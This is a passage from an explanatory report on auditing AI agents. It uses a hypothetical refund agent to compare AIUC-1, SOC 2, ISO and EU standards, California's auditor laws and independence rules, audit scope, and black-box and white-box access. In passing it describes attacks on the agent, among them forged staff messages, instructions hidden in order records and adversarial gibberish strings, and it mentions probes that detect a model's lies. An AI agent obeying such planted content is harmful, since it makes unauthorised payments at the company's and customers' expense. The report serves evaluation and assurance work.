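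### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to the refund company's second statement because it requires tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the standard in 2025 and sponsors it. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to build insurance, audit and certification for AI agents.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the standard's requirements and controls. AIUC submitted the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard's 15 July release has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many resemble those of a management system standard, such as naming a person to approve each important change. Others concern the agent's powers. For example, a company must restrict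 the tools the agent can use and should cap the size or number of the agent's transactions.

Six of the requirements have titles that call for third-party testing. They cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's intended subject, risks the company has defined for itself, invented facts, and tool calls (commands an agent sends to other software, for example to issue a payment). The company must repeat these tests at least every three months. The requirement on adversarial attacks calls for a testing programme, but nothing in its text requires an outsider to run it. AIUC lists that test among its external evaluations, so an outsider seems to run it in practice.

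Audit firms accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls, which covers governance, policies and processes. A buyer therefore relies mainly on AIUC, not the better-known audit firm, for evidence about robustness.

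According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer service agents, a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the quarterly tests continue. At the refund company's pace of 180 changes a year, about 45 changes would reach customers between tests. AIUC-1 covers that interval by requiring the company to decide which changes need formal approval and to test those versions itself before release. Its example is a change that moves the agent's evaluation score by 10%. That threshold would be far too loose for the refund agent. If the share of misleading requests it handles correctly fell from 99% to 96.6%, the score would drop by less than 3%, but the number of wrong payments would more than triple.

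The published requirements and controls also contain no pass mark for the tests. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, reports that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. These rates are valuable, and neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor SOC 2 requires them. But AIUC leaves the organisation that uses the agent to decide whether the rates are good enough, and expects it to set acceptance criteria and a risk tolerance.

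Certified companies do not always publish their rates. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG had its aIQ Capture agent certified after more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The result does not show how many minor vulnerabilities the testers found or how they separated minor from major. The 900 tests also covered several kinds of failure, so readers may overestimate how precisely they measured any one kind. If 150 of them were attempts to plant hidden instructions and all 150 failed, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 2%, at a 95% confidence level. That estimate assumes that the 150 attempts resembled the ones real attackers would make.

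#### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering that *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as combined assurance for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

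The two parts complement each other. A SOC 2 examination can show whether the refund company controlled its releases over a whole year, and AIUC-1 tests can show how the agent responded to attacks on particular days. But neither result automatically fills the gap in the other. If the quarterly tests covered four versions of the agent, a clean SOC 2 opinion would not extend their results to other versions customers used. A reader of the combined report should check whether both parts cover the same agent, and which versions the tests covered.

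What "comprehensive" means also depends on what the company includes. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agents to certify, and which tools and data the certificate covers. AIUC has since proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, but the July requirements and controls do not include one. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society groups. His warning fits the society group in the July text, where the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. It fits the safety group less well, since that group includes three of the quarterly outside tests.

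#### The sponsor's commercial interests

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it and many ratings turned out too high. AIUC earns money from every certificate it issues, and each one may also lead to an insurance sale.

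AIUC's founders answer that a lenient test would cost them money, because they would bear losses on certified agents. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on who pays the claims. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that the policies cover losses of up to $50 million and that other insurers back them. The larger those insurers' share of a loss, the weaker AIUC's incentive to be strict. AIUC also has no such incentive for agents that are certified but not insured, or for harms that the policy excludes.

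In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and gives two pieces of advice that do not obviously serve that interest. It tells regulators not to substitute certification for their own judgment, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". The AICPA also has an interest, since its members carry out the SOC 2 half of the new offering. These interests give a buyer good reason to ask for the test results as well as the certificate, though they do not make the results wrong.

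### The European standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards to give providers of high-risk AI more detailed instructions than the AI Act does. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption begins only when the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

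The quality management standard, prEN 18286, has been the furthest along ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). CEN and CENELEC opened it for public comment at the end of October 2025, and in the same month they shortened their procedures so that the main AI standards could appear by the end of 2026. Delays to the standards were one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. In December 2026, an auditor can use the drafts as a guide to what regulators will probably expect, but should check the Official Journal before telling a client that following any of them brings legal protection.

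Much of prEN 18286 looks like ISO/IEC 42001, but its purpose is to help providers meet a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, which can include profit and speed, so a provider can't rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show that it meets Article 17 of the Act. An auditor who works with prEN 18286 still mostly examines procedures and records, and a good result supports conclusions about robustness similar to those from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

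The standards that directly address Article 15 are prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. They should help a provider choose measures, plan tests and protect a system against attacks such as poisoned training data. They are unlikely to set a single acceptable failure rate, because they have to cover exam grading, credit scoring and medical devices. The Act already leaves part of this to the provider, which must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. An auditor can test that declared figure, as with the refund company's 1%.

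Article 44 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, limits a notified body's certificate for a high-risk system to four years for the sensitive uses in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend the certificate after a new assessment. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. AIUC-1 tests are only three months apart, whereas these certificates can last for years, so the certificate's reliability depends heavily on how closely the notified body and the provider monitor the system in the meantime.

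### Methods and guidance without a pass mark

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with robustness more directly than any management system standard. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. It groups them into statistical methods, which measure performance on many inputs; formal methods, which use mathematical proof; and empirical methods, which rely on trials and expert judgment. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. ISO has also been developing a part on statistical methods.

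A simple formal check starts with one input *x* and a distance *ε*. The assessor tries to prove that the network *f* gives the same answer for every input within that distance:

> *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ whose distance from *x* is at most *ε*.

For an image classifier, *x* might be a photograph of a stop sign, and *ε* might allow every pixel to become up to 2% brighter or darker. A proof would cover every altered photograph within that limit, which sample tests cannot do. The proof would not cover a photograph with a sticker on the sign or a 3% change in brightness.

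The series doesn't set a pass mark because the right *ε* depends on the use. Some mistakes that are acceptable in a phone app for sorting holiday pictures would be unacceptable in a car. Someone also has to decide how many of the starting photographs must pass.

The refund agent is a harder case because there is no obvious way to measure how far a lie is from the truth. "My parcel never arrived" is the same sentence whether the customer is honest or lying, and the right answer depends on the delivery record. Existing proof tools have also mostly handled networks much smaller than a language model. The series is therefore more useful to the refund company for planning statistical tests than for proving the agent safe.

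NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance and separate from NIST's older framework for security and privacy controls. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" a system's context and possible harms, "measure" tests and monitoring, and "manage" decisions about the risks. As Zeltser notes, organisations cannot get certified against it directly, so there is no certificate that could expire.

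Outcome 2.7 of the "measure" function covers security and resilience. NIST's suggested actions for it, which myctrl.tools reproduces, include limiting the rate of requests, changing safeguards in response to tests and real attacks, and sharing information about attack patterns with other organisations. An auditor could ask the refund company for evidence of each. But NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, because the framework is meant for every sector and every kind of AI. Two companies could follow it equally well even if one accepts a wrong-payment rate of 1% and the other 5%.

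### Three standards and a 3.4% failure rate

Suppose a deployed refund agent wrongly pays 3.4% of misleading requests, even though all 180 changes to it passed the 500-case test. Whether an outside auditor discovers this depends on the audit standard, what the company has already measured, and which false claims get refunds.

| Situation | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 with processing integrity | AIUC-1 |
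|---|---|---|---|
| The company's monthly checks show 3.4%, and nobody acted | The auditor would probably notice | The accountant would probably notice if the checks are among the listed controls | The auditor might notice while reviewing controls |
| Nobody has measured the rate; most wrong payments follow forged staff messages | The auditor would not learn the rate | The accountant would not learn the rate | Adversarial tests would probably reveal the weakness |
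| Nobody has measured the rate; most wrong payments follow false delivery reports | The auditor would not learn the rate | The accountant would not learn the rate | Testers would look for it only if the company had listed wrong refunds as a risk |

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who saw the monthly figures would compare them with the company's 1% target and ask what it did about the difference. Without any figures, the auditor could still object that the company never checks whether it meets its target. That finding might lead the company to discover the problem itself.

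The SOC 2 accountant could find no exception to report despite many wrong payments. If the listed control is a monthly review meant to detect wrong payments, and the review detects many, the control has worked. The accountant would have grounds for an exception only if the company had also promised to investigate or correct what the review found. If the only relevant control is the release gate, the accountant would find passing scores in the sample and have no reason to report an exception.

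AIUC-1 does better with forged messages than with false delivery reports, because forged messages resemble the attacks that its adversarial tests already include. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and describes tests that try to make an agent use the wrong tool or exceed its authority. An agent that believes a false delivery report uses the right tool to make a payment within its limit, but for a false reason. A tester who looks only for forbidden actions would record nothing wrong.

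The quarterly tests will cover such payments only if the company includes them in its risk taxonomy, the list of possible harms that AIUC-1 requires it to keep. The tests also need enough requests. If an agent's true rate of wrong payments is 3.4%, a test with only 100 misleading requests has about a 14% chance of producing no more than one wrong payment, and the agent would then appear to meet the 1% limit.

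Under any of these standards, the refund company can go beyond the minimum by adding its full robustness claim to the audit criteria, including the kinds of deception and the 1% limit, and hiring a tester to check it. This would cost more than a certificate alone, and the tester might find that the claim is false. A buyer who wants to know about wrong payments should therefore ask whether the company included that claim.

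## Who may audit and how independence is secured

To check both statements in the refund company's file, an outside team needs more kinds of skill than one firm usually has. For the 180 test records, it needs people who know how controls fail, for instance because the release manager can edit the log of their own approvals. For the 1% claim, it needs people who can attack a language model, perhaps by hiding instructions in an order record. It also needs someone who knows refund fraud, such as a retail investigator, because a specialist in language models may never think of the customer who returns a box with a brick in it.

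Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, from assurance professionals, who have experience with governance, controls and evidence. She adds that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A firm can hire specialists to fill its gaps, but the lead auditor then signs a conclusion that rests partly on work outside their expertise. The lead auditor therefore needs to know enough to question that work. For example, if the model testers report eight wrong payments in 1,000 requests, the lead auditor should ask which version they tested and how many requests contained forged messages.

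Desai criticised the White House accord for not defining a qualified assessor. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessor's work. Her own firm sells such assessments and is well placed to meet these requirements. Still, certification bodies already work under similar rules.

### Rules for certification bodies

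ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for any body that certifies management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), both certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them use the new standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) has published its document review checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which sets out clauses from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 together.

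Many of the impartiality clauses in ISO/IEC 17021-1 concern consulting. A certification body may not sell advice on management systems, carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies, or outsource its audits to a consultancy. It also may not suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultant. A body that has done a client's internal audits should wait at least two years before certifying that client's system. The same waiting period applies to an individual auditor who has advised the client.

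ISO/IEC 42006 extends the consulting ban to advice on AI, information security, data protection and risk management. It also bars certifiers from getting around the ban on internal audits by calling them "inspections" or "assessments". Certifiers may still teach public courses and check whether a client is ready for its audit. If they find that the refund company's 500 cases include no forged messages, they can report the weakness, but they may not recommend a specific solution.

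The competence rules require each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of audit training and, within the past five years, at least ten days of auditing management systems or three such audits. Every team member must know the general terms, processes and risks of the client's business sector. The team as a whole must understand machine learning methods and software development.

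These rules cover two of the skills the refund audit needs, examining controls and knowing something about the business. They are weaker on testing, since a person could meet all of them without having tried to fool a language model. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, team leaders can also count experience of three information security audits in place of three AI management audits. A certificate issued in 2026 may therefore come from a team whose leader is new to auditing AI.

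NABCB's assessors go through the certifier's documents clause by clause, mark whether each requirement is met, and add comments. This review has the same limit as the refund company's compliance file, because a certifier can have an excellent written policy on conflicts of interest and still ignore it. Accreditation bodies therefore also visit certifiers and watch some of their audits, but they can't watch most of them. Certifiers also pay for their accreditation, which gives them some influence over the accreditation body, though less than a client has over its auditor.

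A firm can issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without being accredited. A buyer who receives one should check with the accreditation body that the certifier's accreditation covers this standard, because a firm may be accredited only for information security.

The accountants who sign SOC 2 reports hold state licences, and other accountants review samples of their work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help these reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 engagements. For AIUC-1, the only accreditation comes from the standard's own sponsor.

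### California's registry of AI auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation has for its AI and needs in order to comply with state law. The law does not require any company to have such an audit. An auditor who checks the refund company's release gate only against ISO/IEC 42001 would probably not have to register, because state law does not require the company to follow that standard. A team that only attacks the agent and counts wrong payments could also argue that it need not register, because it assesses the AI's behaviour and not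 the controls around it.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its business details, its certifications, the California laws it audits under, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must list the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of the auditor's methods, though the auditor may redact trade secrets. The law requires no examination or minimum experience, but auditors must make sure their teams have the necessary skills. The agency can remove a registered auditor that breaks the rules. The registry will carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement by the state.

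The conflict rules are stricter than the entry requirements:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as one.
- An auditor may not evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
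- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing the audit, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Under the final text, the lead auditor can start negotiating for a job at the refund company the day after the work ends. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, and the final rule does little to address that incentive.

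The auditor must give the client a report covering the audit's scope, results, supporting evidence and limitations, and must keep the evidence for ten years. The report also includes a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. The signature makes it easier to hold the auditor responsible for careless work, but it does not guarantee how the AI behaves, because an auditor could truthfully sign after checking 180 release records without sending the agent any requests.

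Licensed accountants must register too, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and report content by following their profession's own standards, provided the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This spares accountants from following two overlapping sets of rules, but an accountant and a software testing firm could audit the same agent under different rules and answer to different regulators.

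### What SB 813 adds, and Virginia's study

Registration under AB 1405 mainly shows that an auditor has filed its information and accepted the rules. The second California law, SB 813, creates a status for auditors that have demonstrated expertise and calls them independent verification organisations (final text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop the application requirements and criteria for this status, and procedures for suspending or ending it.

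The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is free of the client's control. Applicants must also submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. These criteria come closer to requiring the skills needed to test the 1% claim than anything in AB 1405. A verification organisation may charge the client market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. It must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

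The scheme is voluntary, as Senator Jerry McNerney's office emphasised when the governor signed the bill. A company that hires one of these organisations gets a limited legal benefit, because a court may treat an audit that followed an identified standard as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. An early version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered much stronger protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. That presumption could have been worth millions in a lawsuit, and it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

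Virginia has so far only ordered a study of a similar framework for independent verification organisations. House Bill 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology to consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, how other states assess AI, and what a framework would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

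### Should a registry wait for audit standards?

Business groups that opposed AB 1405 argued mainly that it was premature. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce said that AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. She argued that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The Business Software Alliance made a similar argument to the Senate committee and added that the field lacks the resources for AI audits. It preferred impact assessments, which companies can do themselves.

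Supporters replied that a registry would help the profession develop. TechEquity Action told the same committee that a new field needs structure and standards to grow, and that the bill would help auditors document and improve their methods. Oakland Privacy said companies new to audits need somewhere to look for auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology took a middle position, telling CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations but welcoming the California laws as a first step.

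The opponents are right that registration will not make audits comparable. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few exist for the robustness of a refund agent. Two registered auditors could set very different tests for the same 1% claim. Some buyers will also take a state registration number as a mark of quality, despite the notice on the website.

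The argument for waiting is much weaker for conflicts of interest, because a rule against auditors assessing their own work does not depend on an agreed method for attacking refund agents. The opponents had themselves complained that no framework governs auditors' conduct, and AB 1405 supplies part of one. An analysis by the California Legislature records a further objection, that the bill mandates audits before enough qualified auditors exist, but the final text regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The 2029 start also leaves more than two years to develop standards, although *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a plan for a state commission to write them that was left out of the final law.

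### When the audited company chooses and pays

Under every scheme described so far, the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the company influence that the rules against success fees do not remove. Suppose the refund company pays $100,000 a year and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for four more years, worth $400,000. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, it costs the auditor an average of $160,000 in future fees. That is more than this year's fee, even though the contract does not tie the fee to the result.

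Letting a company choose its auditor can distort the outcome even if every auditor is honest. Auditors can reasonably disagree about whether 12 untested releases out of 180 are a serious failure. If each has a 30% chance of taking the lenient view, a company that consults five of them has an 83% chance of finding at least one lenient auditor to hire. The company can also narrow the audit's scope, for example by leaving forged messages out of the test.

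An auditor has reasons to resist pressure from a client to be lenient. A scandal can drive away other clients, and a negligent auditor may face lawsuits or lose its licence or accreditation. But these consequences are uncertain and may come years later, while the client decides on renewal every year. They deter auditors least in a new field with few agreed standards, because it is hard to prove that a lenient audit was negligent.

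The usual remedies address different parts of this problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A fee that does not depend on the result | A direct reward for a clean report | The hope of future contracts |
| A ban on auditing controls one helped design | The temptation to defend one's own work | The client's power to choose and pay |
| Rotation of auditors | Long, comfortable relationships | The company's choice of each new auditor |
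| Pooled funding | Direct payment by the client | The client's influence, if it still chooses |
| Appointment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Dependence on the regulator's skill and independence |
| Review of the auditor's work | Some of the safety of careless work | Problems the reviewers do not look for |

The first two rules are the easiest to adopt and already appear in law. Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the result, while AB 1405 and the ISO standards bar auditors from checking their own work. In a small field, the second rule can exclude the people best able to attack the refund agent if they also advised the company on its defences.

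Rotation is common in financial auditing. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step aside after five years, and EU law generally makes such companies change audit firms after ten. AB 1405 has no rotation rule. A new auditor may be more suspicious than the old one, but has to learn the system and may miss a problem that the old one would have recognised. Rotation also does little about the $160,000 if the company can dismiss the auditor early. It works better with a fixed term that the client cannot end without good reason, because the auditor then risks much less by reporting a failure.

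Anthropic, which would itself be evaluated, has suggested that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding. The Assembly committee's analysis reproduces this proposal, along with one for licensing evaluators. Developers might each pay into the pool according to their revenue, and the pool would pay the evaluators. But under Anthropic's proposal each developer would still choose its own evaluator, so evaluators who want more work would still have to please developers.

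Having a regulator appoint the auditor deals with that problem most directly. The regulator could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, so a company would gain nothing by sounding them out. Federal lawmakers have considered a weaker arrangement. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the committee describes, a federal centre would license verification organisations, receive their results and discipline those that broke the rules, but large developers would still hire the organisation themselves. Full appointment needs a regulator that understands the work and can resist political pressure. Random assignment may also send an expert in medical imaging to audit a retailer.

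Review is useful alongside any of the others. A reviewer could take ten of the releases that the refund company's auditor sampled, pull the original records and check whether they support the findings. For the robustness test, the reviewer could rerun 50 of the requests on the same version of the agent. Auditors who know their work may be checked have a reason to keep evidence and do the work properly, even if the reviewer looks at only one audit in twenty.

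The refund company can apply several of these remedies without waiting for a law. It could let a large customer or its independent directors choose the auditor, agree on a fixed three-year term and allow another firm to inspect the audit file. Giving up the choice of auditor would probably do the most for the report's credibility, and I expect many companies to resist it.

### The Delve allegations

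All these remedies assume that the auditor does some independent work. In March 2026, one or more former customers of Delve, a start-up that used AI to automate compliance paperwork, alleged that audits of its customers often involved none. *Delve*, published under the pseudonym DeepDelver, accused the company of giving customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and of producing near-identical reports that outside auditors simply approved. The allegations concern SOC 2 and other security and privacy audits, not tests of AI, but the refund company could buy the same kind of report.

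The accusers worked from a leaked internal spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve, which had been valued at $300 million. The accusations come from anonymous former customers, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats them as unproven.

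Delve disputes these claims. According to Inc., Delve says the reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates. In a later statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, Delve said it was not an auditor and had never signed an audit report. It said independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certifications.

SOC 2 reports share a lot of standard language, so similar wording proves little by itself. Similar descriptions of different companies' systems, tests and results would be much harder to explain. An auditor who signs a conclusion that someone else wrote before the evidence arrived has not reached it independently, whoever owns the template. Judging independence therefore requires knowing who wrote the findings, when they wrote them, and what the auditor did before signing.

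A reader of the refund company's report can check some of this. The auditor should be able to say which of the 180 releases it sampled, whom it interviewed and how it got the list of releases. A list taken directly from the deployment software is better evidence than one supplied by a compliance vendor that also drafts the report. The reader can ask whether the vendor recommended the auditor or pays it, and whether anyone drafted findings before the fieldwork began. Contacting the auditor directly and looking up its licence or accreditation also helps.

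An auditor's record across clients can also be revealing. If one in ten genuine audits would find at least one exception, the chance that 50 separate audits all come back clean is about 0.5%. A long run of clean reports might still have an innocent explanation, such as clients fixing every problem before the audit starts, but the auditor should then have records of the problems and repairs.

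## What the auditor is allowed to see

Even a skilled, independent auditor can judge only what the company gives them access to. The contract usually sets the audit's scope (the systems, uses and dates it covers) and the auditor's access (what they may query, inspect or read). Gaps in either limit what the auditor can conclude.

### Choosing the scope

An audit scope that names only the refund agent's language model leaves out the instructions, filters and tools around it. The company could change any of these without changing the model, and the agent might then be easier for customers to cheat. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Their examples include a new tool, a looser filter and a rule that sends some users to a different model.

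The scope also has to cover every way customers can reach the agent. Suppose they can use web chat or email, and the audit covers only chat. A tester sends 1,000 misleading requests through chat, and the agent wrongly pays seven, so it meets the 1% limit. By email, customers can attach documents, and the agent accepts forged letters from couriers, so it wrongly pays 14% of misleading requests. If a fifth of all misleading requests arrive by email, the overall rate of wrong payments is about 3.4%. The auditor can truthfully report that the chat agent met its limit, but a reader who remembers only that "the refund agent passed" will believe something false. This can happen without anyone lying, since the email service may belong to another department.

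The choice of audit dates can be misleading in a similar way. The company could end the audit period on 31 October and leave out the holiday season, when orders are unusual and staff are busy.

It is easy to forget that companies also use their agents internally. Support staff may have their own version of the agent, with a higher payment limit and fewer filters. If they paste customers' emails into it, any lies in those emails reach it too. Internal use matters even more at the companies that develop the largest models, because their staff may use a powerful model long before the public can. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that focused on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text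 a model writes while working towards an answer).

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part as if it settled the risk of the whole. They want every audit report to list what the auditor left out and why, and auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. A precise title also helps. METR published separate reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. Each title names the section reviewed, so it would be hard to mistake either review for approval of the whole report.

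### Three kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the case that querying a system is not enough, and much of the later work on access builds on theirs. They distinguish three main kinds:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor choose inputs and see the outputs.
- **White-box access** opens the model itself. The auditor can read its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a request), and can train it further.
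- **Outside-the-box access** covers the code, training data, documents, deployment details and results of internal tests. In an audit of a company it also includes interviews with staff.

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access. For example, the auditor might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, but not the model's weights.

| Access | Questions it can answer about the refund agent | Questions it cannot answer |
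|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How many of these 1,000 misleading requests does it pay? Does this forged staff message work? | Why did it pay? Is there a phrase nobody tried that always works? Did the model or a separate filter stop the attack? |
| White-box | Can a search algorithm find wording that triggers a payment? Does a little extra training remove the model's caution? | Did staff run the release test? Which lies do customers actually tell? |
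| Outside-the-box | Did engineers tune the agent on the 500 test cases? Who can edit the notes in an order record? Which wrong payments does the company already know about? | How does the agent respond to a lie nobody has tried? |

Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because, as in red teaming, a limited number of queries cannot prove that no weakness exists. White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An attack algorithm can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output and follow the most promising direction, while a black-box tester mostly has to guess. This method works best on images because pixels, unlike words, can change slightly, but researchers have adapted it to text. Some of the resulting attacks are strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

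*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and shows how that system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, since a minimum need not be sufficient. Both positions count against an audit based only on documents, which has outside-the-box access but not black-box access.

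If the refund company rents its language model, it may be unable to grant white-box access, because the vendor holds the weights and has little reason to show them to a retailer's auditor.

#### How much does deeper access help?

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large the probe was.

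In one task, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger probe generally reduced the error much more than deeper access did. Goyal and colleagues explain that the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs, because the answer is calculated from their averages. The refund agent's rate of wrong payments is also an average of outputs, so an auditor checking the 1% claim would probably gain more from extra requests than from the weights. Even if the agent makes no wrong payments, the auditor needs about 300 misleading requests to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A company could prevent this test by limiting the number of queries.

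Internal access mattered more for detecting whether a language model was lying. The score for this task runs from 0.5, for guessing, to 1, for perfect separation of lies from honest answers. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. But on kinds of lies missing from the training examples, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, so an auditor with internal access still can't rely on such a probe to catch an unfamiliar kind of lie.

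Time and information matter too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate from access to the model, because an evaluator with generous technical access may have no time to use it. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three access levels, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It matches these to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code of practice, which doesn't define the term concretely. It suggests the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in ability or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

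### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer deserves. At higher levels, the auditor needs more access and time and takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, chains of thought, word probabilities and some internal information | Little; the auditor mostly accepts what the company says |
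| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs and interviews across departments | Can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but assumes no active deception |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Can catch most concealment, but not very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Designed to catch deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

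They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, AAL-1 was the highest level existing practice had reached, and most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they call both dates uncertain. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

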